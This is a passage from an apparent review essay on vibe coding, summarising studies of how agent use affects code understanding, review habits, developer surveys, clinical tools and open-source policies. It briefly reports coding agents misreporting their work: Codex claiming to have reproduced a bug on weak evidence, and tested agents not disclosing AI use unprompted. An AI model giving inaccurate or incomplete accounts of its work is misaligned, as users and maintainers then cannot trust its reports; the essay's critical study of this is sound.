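| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the second row, so the agent group could barely recognise their own code. That row is partly a test of memory, and someone could understand a program without remembering which of two equivalent forms it uses. The third row is more worrying, because the students could see the code and still had trouble saying what it did. But the groups were equally good at predicting the effects of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understand how a website behaves and only lack knowledge of its code.

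All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their pages using the limited chatbot, for example by adding a reset button. The agent group did about as well as the others, scoring an estimated 4 points higher, with an interval from 16 points lower to 24 higher. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent group gained 18 points from starting with a better page and lost 20 from understanding it less. These two estimates are based partly on correlations, so they are less reliable than the comparison between the groups.

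Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 15 people in which GitHub Copilot improved performance on an existing codebase but not understanding of it. They also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. All these experiments involve small groups and short tasks. Nobody seems to have tested how well vibe coders understand a program they have been changing through an agent for months.

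### How often agent users look at the code

One likely reason for poor understanding is that people using an agent look at the code less often. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) observed 11 students for two 20-minute sessions each. Each student used the Cursor agent in one session and GitHub's Copilot Chat in the other. They worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar web application in the other.

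The researchers divided the sessions into cycles, each covering the checks a student made between one round of prompting and the next. On their own projects, students read code in 29 percent of cycles with the agent and 73 percent with the chat assistant. On the unfamiliar application, the figures were 34 and 62 percent. Across both kinds of project, students looked at the running program in 83 percent of cycles with the agent and 47 percent with the chat assistant. With the agent, they most often went directly from the prompt to the running program.

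The figures for students' own projects come from five people who used the agent and six others who used the chat assistant. Part of the difference is also due to the tools. Students using Copilot Chat had to open the code to apply changes themselves, whereas Cursor edited it for them. Schutz and colleagues did not test how well the students understood the code.

They also recorded electrical activity from the students' scalps (EEG). An index of mental effort was about 30 percent higher with the agent than with the chat assistant, and a measure of motivation stayed close to neutral. The researchers conclude that delegating made the students lose interest without making the work easier. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the recordings for agent use on students' own projects come from only three people, and the researchers chose to describe the EEG results without testing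 them statistically.

### When the agent's report is hard to read

People who skip the code can still learn what the agent did from its account, if they can follow it. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (October 2026) examined this kind of writing in 45 coding sessions for *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* Nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each looked for and fixed bugs in five public projects.

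The researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, including rare word combinations, long strings of nouns, and verbs for living things applied to objects. One model wrote that a function "swallows that and returns False", presumably meaning that it hides an error. Claude Opus 5 reported that every test "was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so this probably means that each test failed on the old code, as a test for a bug should. A user who doesn't know the jargon could easily mistake this for bad news.

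All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did in comparable texts, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things. For coding, the comparable texts were posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which differ from reports on finished work. Clark and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the models' reports and answer questions about them, so they identified likely obstacles to understanding but did not measure how much readers missed.

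They suspect that training rewards correct answers and short text, with too little weight on whether a person can follow it. To test whether this was possible, they trained a small model to describe events in sentences and penalised it for length. It learned to drop optional words such as "that", even in kinds of sentence it had not been trained on. This shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that the commercial models acquired their style this way. The style can also improve between versions, as Opus 5.5 scored as easier to read than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across coding, chat and essays.

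### Misleading signs of progress

In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, published on the fast.ai site, Rachel Thomas (2026) argues that vibe coding gives people a false sense of progress and control. Thomas compares it to modern slot machines, which play the sounds of a win even when a player bets 20 cents and gets only 15 back. The amount of code and the agent's visible activity can likewise feel like progress, and the user may find out only weeks later that the program has hidden bugs or is too complicated to change. Thomas quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months building tools with Claude and felt great about many that he then hardly used or that did not work as he had expected.

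Thomas also thinks that choosing between options a model proposes gives people a false sense of control, because a programmer working alone would have considered different ones. The audits of default choices make this plausible. Somebody who picks one of three suggested databases is still choosing from a list the model produced.

There is good evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their speed. Thomas cites METR's first trial, in which developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But people seem to judge their understanding better. In the studies by Balepur and colleagues and by Oertel and colleagues, participants who said they understood their code better also tended to do better on the tests. Agent users in the Balepur study rated their understanding lower and still preferred the agent, so they knowingly accepted understanding less of their code.

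The comparison with gambling also understates how much control vibe coders have. Slot machine players can't change their odds, but students who knew more computer science got better results from vibe coding in the Zurich study, and specific feedback often makes an agent correct its mistakes.

### Can tests replace understanding?

A vibe coder might reply that understanding code matters only as a way to get a working program, and that the program works if the tests pass and a model can repair it if it breaks. The experiments above do not refute this, because participants had to do the follow-up work without the agent, which they would have in practice.

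Tests fix what a program does on the inputs somebody has tried. Suppose the expense page decides whether a purchase is tax-deductible from ten yes-or-no facts about it. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Each could lead to either answer, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. After tests on 100 different combinations,

2¹⁰²⁴⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁹²⁴

rules still pass. Nearly all of them are absurd, and a sensible program won't contain them. But a programmer who reads the code and finds three simple conditions knows what happens in the other 924 cases, whereas somebody who has only seen the tests pass has to assume it.

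A computer could run all 1,024 cases, but somebody has to supply the correct answer for each. Karpathy could test his Rust tokenizer thoroughly because he had a Python version to compare it with. Most new programs have no existing version to compare with. If a model writes the tests from the same request as the program, it may misread the request the same way in both.

Tests also don't check how the code is structured. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways, "all correct" in what the program then does. Some extend the existing design, and others are patches that make the next change harder. Testing the program's output can't distinguish the two. Structure matters little if nobody will change the program, so tests come closest to replacing understanding when the required behaviour is fixed and somebody already knows how to recognise it.

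Luu's former employer, Centaur, released processor designs that nobody had reviewed, but its designers had made those designs themselves and presumably understood them. Testing there replaced only a second person's review, while a vibe coder also relies on it in place of understanding the code.

### Can a later model replace understanding?

Naur had only human readers in mind when he wrote that nobody could recover a program's theory from its text. A model can read thousands of lines in minutes and explain them as often as the user asks. Agents also already open most of the fixes to their own pull requests in public projects. If models keep improving, a program that nobody can understand today may be easy to change in a year, so it is reasonable to postpone some of the work of understanding it.

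A later model can't recover reasons that nobody recorded. This often does no harm in vibe-coded software, because many choices were only the earlier model's defaults. But it is hard to tell these apart from the choices the user insisted on. Suppose a user wanted refunds to count in the month of the original purchase. A later model might treat this unusual rule as a bug and replace it with the common one. Keeping the original requests with the code would help, as would a test for each unusual choice.

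The user also has to know whether the later model has succeeded. Six of the Rostock participants described getting stuck in loops of pasting in an error message, getting new code and seeing it fail again. This left them with neither a working program nor a better idea of the problem. When a model reports success, somebody still has to check, and the model's own evidence may not be enough, as Luu found with the bug that Codex reported it had reproduced.

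A direct test would have two groups of people use the same agent to make a series of changes to the same program, with only one group understanding the code. The researchers would check the results with hidden tests. If the groups did equally well, understanding would matter much less than Naur thought, at least for programs of that size.

### The comparison with compilers

Programmers stopped reading machine instructions long ago because they trust compilers to produce them. Perhaps they can stop reading code for the same reason, with English as the new programming language.

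The difference is that a programming language has rules for what each program means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. If s is a program and C(s) is the compiler's translation of it, then

result of C(s) on x = result the language's rules give for s on x

for every input x that the rules cover. (Where the rules allow several results, the translation has to give one of them.) This holds for inputs nobody has tried. Compilers do have bugs, but a bug is a violation of known rules. A programmer can demonstrate it with a short example, and one correction fixes it for everyone who updates.

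There is no such equation for a request in English. "Make a page for logging expenses" does not specify what should happen to a refund, so there is no correct behavior to compare the code's handling of refunds with. A model can also fail to follow the clear parts of a request, as happened in the experiments on unusual instructions.

Randomness is not the main problem. If a user set a model to pick the most probable token every time, the same prompt would give the same code under the same conditions, but that code could still be wrong. Conversely, two compilers can produce quite different instructions from one program, and this rarely bothers anyone because both sets of instructions have to do what the program specifies.

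A model's code can come with a similar guarantee if somebody writes an exact specification and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it. The user then doesn't need to trust the model or read its code, but somebody has to understand the specification. This gives people a shorter text to understand, much as programming languages did.

Programmers who use a compiler keep the source code and make their changes there. Vibe coders usually change the generated code instead, through one request after another, while the early requests stay behind in old chat sessions. To work as programmers do with a compiler, they would have to keep one description of the whole program, edit it for every change and generate the code from it again. Even then, the model could fill any gap in the description differently each time.

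## What developers say about when they delegate

Developers usually have no trial to consult when deciding whether to delegate a task, so they go by experience. Researchers have studied that experience by watching developers work, surveying them and collecting what they publish.

### Tasks they hand over and tasks they keep

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues report a study, run between August and October 2025, of developers with at least three years of professional experience. They watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others, who averaged almost 13 years of experience. They had emailed 4,141 GitHub users with some connection to AI-related projects, and about 6 percent replied, so the respondents probably like agents more than most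 developers do.

The table shows how many respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for various kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate | 25 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
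| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

The survey asked open questions, and most respondents didn't mention most kinds of work, so these numbers don't show what share of all developers hold each view. But they fit the earlier calculation. Boilerplate takes little time to specify, and a model's default is often what the user wants. Business logic depends on knowledge the developer would have to write down, and in high-stakes work a missed fault can do serious harm.

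One of the observed developers said he had moved a project to React, a JavaScript library, in three days instead of the two weeks he would have needed by hand. Huang and colleagues suspect this went well because React is so common and the existing code provided a structure. Another developer had asked for an animated web banner about 30 times without getting the effect they wanted.

Respondents disagreed most about using agents for planning. Some who did so wanted their ideas challenged but made the decisions themselves. Nobody in the survey thought an agent could replace human judgment.

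### Plans and supervision

Eleven of the 13 observed developers were adding features, and all eleven controlled the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, and the others revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish theirs. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. For the typical developer, the agent carried out about two steps per prompt. Working in small steps makes each check shorter and lets the developer reject an unwanted default before the agent builds on it.

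Nine developers, all working in their own field, reviewed every change. Three working outside their field let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code. They ran the program, watched what the agent did and refused some of the packages it tried to install. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

The study's title is therefore too strong. The three developers on unfamiliar ground supervised the agent closely, but they judged its work mainly by how the program ran, which is close to vibe coding in the strict sense. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that experienced developers read less of the code when they know less about the subject, which is also when they are least able to predict what might go wrong.

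### How they skim, test and step in

In March and April 2025, Sarkar and Drosos found videos of programmers working on serious projects with plenty of spoken commentary. The programmers often mixed vague wishes and exact instructions in one prompt. One began with very short requests and added detail only if the model misinterpreted them. Another preferred longer prompts because short ones left too much room for error.

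When the code arrived, the programmers skimmed it, looking at how much the model had added and deleted, the names of functions and the model's comments. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. Skimming can reveal that the model has called the wrong service, but it would probably miss an expense recorded in the wrong month. Sarkar and Drosos conclude that the programmers mostly avoided trusting the model too much. However, their analysis covers what the programmers did and said on screen, which cannot show how many faults the skimming missed.

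The programmers then ran the application, often with the browser's tools open to catch errors. They took over when an edit was quicker to make than to describe, when the model's code was nearly right, or when they recognised the cause of an error. One programmer looked for the right place in the code while the model was also searching, and stopped the model after finding it first. Another refused to fix an error by hand because that wouldn't fit Karpathy's description of vibe coding.

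They were also performing for an audience. One skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving, and a viewer told another developer that reviewing code was not vibe coding. People working alone may check their code more than these developers did, or less.

### Why people skip checks

For *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe collected 518 statements from 101 blog posts, articles and other informal sources. Of the 132 statements about checking the code, 36 percent described skipping the checks, 18 percent trusting the code without question, 10 percent leaving the checks to the AI, and 29 percent testing or editing by hand.

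These are percentages of statements, not of people. One source could supply several statements, and some came from reporters commenting on other people's work. Fawzy and colleagues overlook this when they write that 29 percent of experienced developers usually adjust or test the code. They also excluded accounts by experienced developers who kept careful oversight, which helps explain why their findings differ so much from those of Huang and colleagues.

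Speed was the motive in 62 percent of the 140 statements about why people vibe code, and careful checking would take some of the time they hoped to save. Fawzy and colleagues suggest three more reasons people skip it: they find generated code confusing, quick early success makes it look correct, and it can be hard to debug because it lacks a clear structure or explanatory comments. These are the researchers' interpretations, and they did not interview the vibe coders.

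Many vibe coders seem to know the risk. Of the 114 statements about quality, 68 percent described the code as fast but flawed. Accepting flaws is reasonable for a throwaway demonstration but dangerous once the demonstration becomes a product, especially if its maker can't read the code and so can't check it later.

### What people who are not programmers can build

Doctors know of many small problems that no software company would find worth solving. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for eye clinics, one of which counts the weeks between injections. Patients who need injections in the eye return every 4 to 16 weeks, and the doctor sets the next interval partly by counting the weeks since the last one. A clinician used prompts to build a calculator with two date fields in under 15 minutes. Ong and colleagues estimate that it saves about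 30 seconds per patient, so after 30 patients it would have saved as much time as it took to build. Someone also reviewed the code, so the calculator was not vibe coded in the strict sense.

The other tool makes a printable eyedrop calendar for patients recovering from cataract surgery. The user enters which eye was operated on, the date, and whether the patient has diabetes. The team built the prototype with Lovable, a website that builds whole applications from descriptions. A mistake could lead a patient to take the wrong drops, and the team planned quality checks and a hospital review before trying the tool in clinics. The team has not yet shown that patients who use the calendar take their drops more reliably.

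Ong and colleagues match the amount of help to the possible harm:

| Who or what the tool affects | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Only its maker, with no patient data | The maker's own testing and basic documentation |
| A team's administration or workflow | A second person to review the logic, and a named person to maintain it |
| Patients, identifiable data or clinical decisions | Formal validation, institutional review and help from professional developers |

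A tool can move down this table without its code changing, for instance when a colleague asks for a copy. The authors also want clinicians to learn some basics, such as keeping old versions and recognising when a program's structure is becoming a mess. They are early adopters, some of whom can program, and two successes don't show how often beginners fail. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of livestreams in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the prompt.

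Some clinical projects are more ambitious. *The VIBE-HI framework* (2026) cites a formula for planning laser eye surgery that ophthalmologists developed entirely through prompts, using data from 1,268 eyes, and then validated. In *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, Wang, Aramburu Núñez and colleagues (2026) report that hospital physicists built software to track the radioactive seeds used in cancer treatment, and that colleagues with minimal coding experience could modify it on their own. This may count against Naur's claim that a program dies with its team, but the result comes from one hospital, and a physicist supervised the work throughout.

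### What open-source maintainers will accept

Open-source maintainers are responsible for code that strangers send them, so their rules show what they consider acceptable. Michels and colleagues report that the Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted contributions but requires contributors to label them. The Rust project is stricter and bans "vibecoded" contributions.

Daniel Stenberg created curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He closed the project's reward programme for security bugs after six years because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. In the talk where he described this, he also praised skilled people who had used AI to find deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools had missed.

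The earlier calculation doesn't cover Stenberg's complaint, because it assumed that whoever delegates the work also checks it. A person who sends in an unchecked report spends almost no time checking and leaves that work to the maintainers. The sender can save time even if the total time spent goes up. Labels and bans are meant to return the checking to the sender, but they depend on honesty, because maintainers often can't tell whether a contributor has read the code. Agents don't reliably help, since the ones Yang and colleagues tested usually didn't disclose AI use on their own.

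### Rising use and falling trust

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on the site's survey of more than 49,000 developers in May and June 2025. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier, and 47 percent used them daily. But only 33 percent trusted the accuracy of the output, down from 43 percent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Twelve percent said they vibe coded, 72 percent said they did not, and another 5 percent emphatically rejected it.

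People can use a tool more while trusting it less if they check its output, and using it more may have shown them more mistakes. The survey can't establish either explanation. Our World in Data notes that respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In 2026, Stack Overflow also reworded its question about use to include agents, so a change from 2025 could partly reflect the new wording.

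### Why the review grades the evidence as weak

Across the 266 sources that Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed, the most common reports are that vibe coding saves time at first and makes software harder to maintain later. The review grades the evidence for both as weak. To arrive at a grade, the researchers counted the results of empirical studies that met their quality standards:

| Outcome | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse | Grade |
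|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term productivity | 34 | 14 | 4 | 3 | Weak |
| Long-term maintainability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | Weak |
| Long-term productivity | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Moderate |

The researchers grade evidence as weak if one study finds an improvement and another finds the opposite, however many studies are on each side. Long-term productivity gets a higher grade with only six results because none of them is positive. When the researchers counted only sources published up to October 2025, they graded the evidence on both short-term productivity and long-term maintainability as moderate. Both grades fell after later studies found opposing results.

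The researchers also tried a looser rule, under which minority results affect the grade only if they make up at least 20 percent of the total. Three of the 55 results on productivity are negative (about 5 percent), and two of the 19 on maintainability are positive (about 11 percent), so both grades would rise to moderate. "Weak" here therefore means that studies disagree, not that the gains or losses are small. The studies could disagree simply because AI helps with some work and hinders other work.

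The evidence itself gives better reasons for caution. Of the 69 sources that dealt directly with vibe coding and reported short-term productivity, only 21 measured it, while 35 relied on people's impressions and 13 only asserted a result. Of the 39 sources on long-term maintainability, 17 only asserted a result. The direction of the results was also difficult to judge. When the second author checked the judgments, the two reviewers initially agreed on 61 percent.

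Advice about safeguards has been evaluated even less. The review found 272 mentions of safeguards such as testing and human review, but only 38 came with an evaluation. Sixteen of those evaluations reported a clear benefit.

### Where self-reports and trials agree

Developers' opinions about which tasks suit AI agree fairly well with the trials. They keep work that involves existing code and unwritten knowledge, and METR found evidence that both contributed to the slowdown in its 2025 trial. The tasks they delegate include small new programs like the one in GitHub's trial, where AI saved the most time. Their accounts of how they review code are also consistent with what researchers have observed. Three-quarters of METR's developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, according to Huang and colleagues, who saw nine of 13 developers in their own study review every change.

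Self-reports are much less reliable about how much time AI saves. About 70 percent of agent users in the Stack Overflow survey said agents saved time on certain tasks, but METR's first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. It is unclear whether the developer who moved his project to React saved more than a week or much less, because nobody did the same work by hand.

People may also supervise agents less closely than they say. A survey respondent who reports reading every line might not always do so. Huang and colleagues watched each developer with a researcher present and for only 45 minutes, which is too short to notice the gradual decline in reviewing that Willison admits to.
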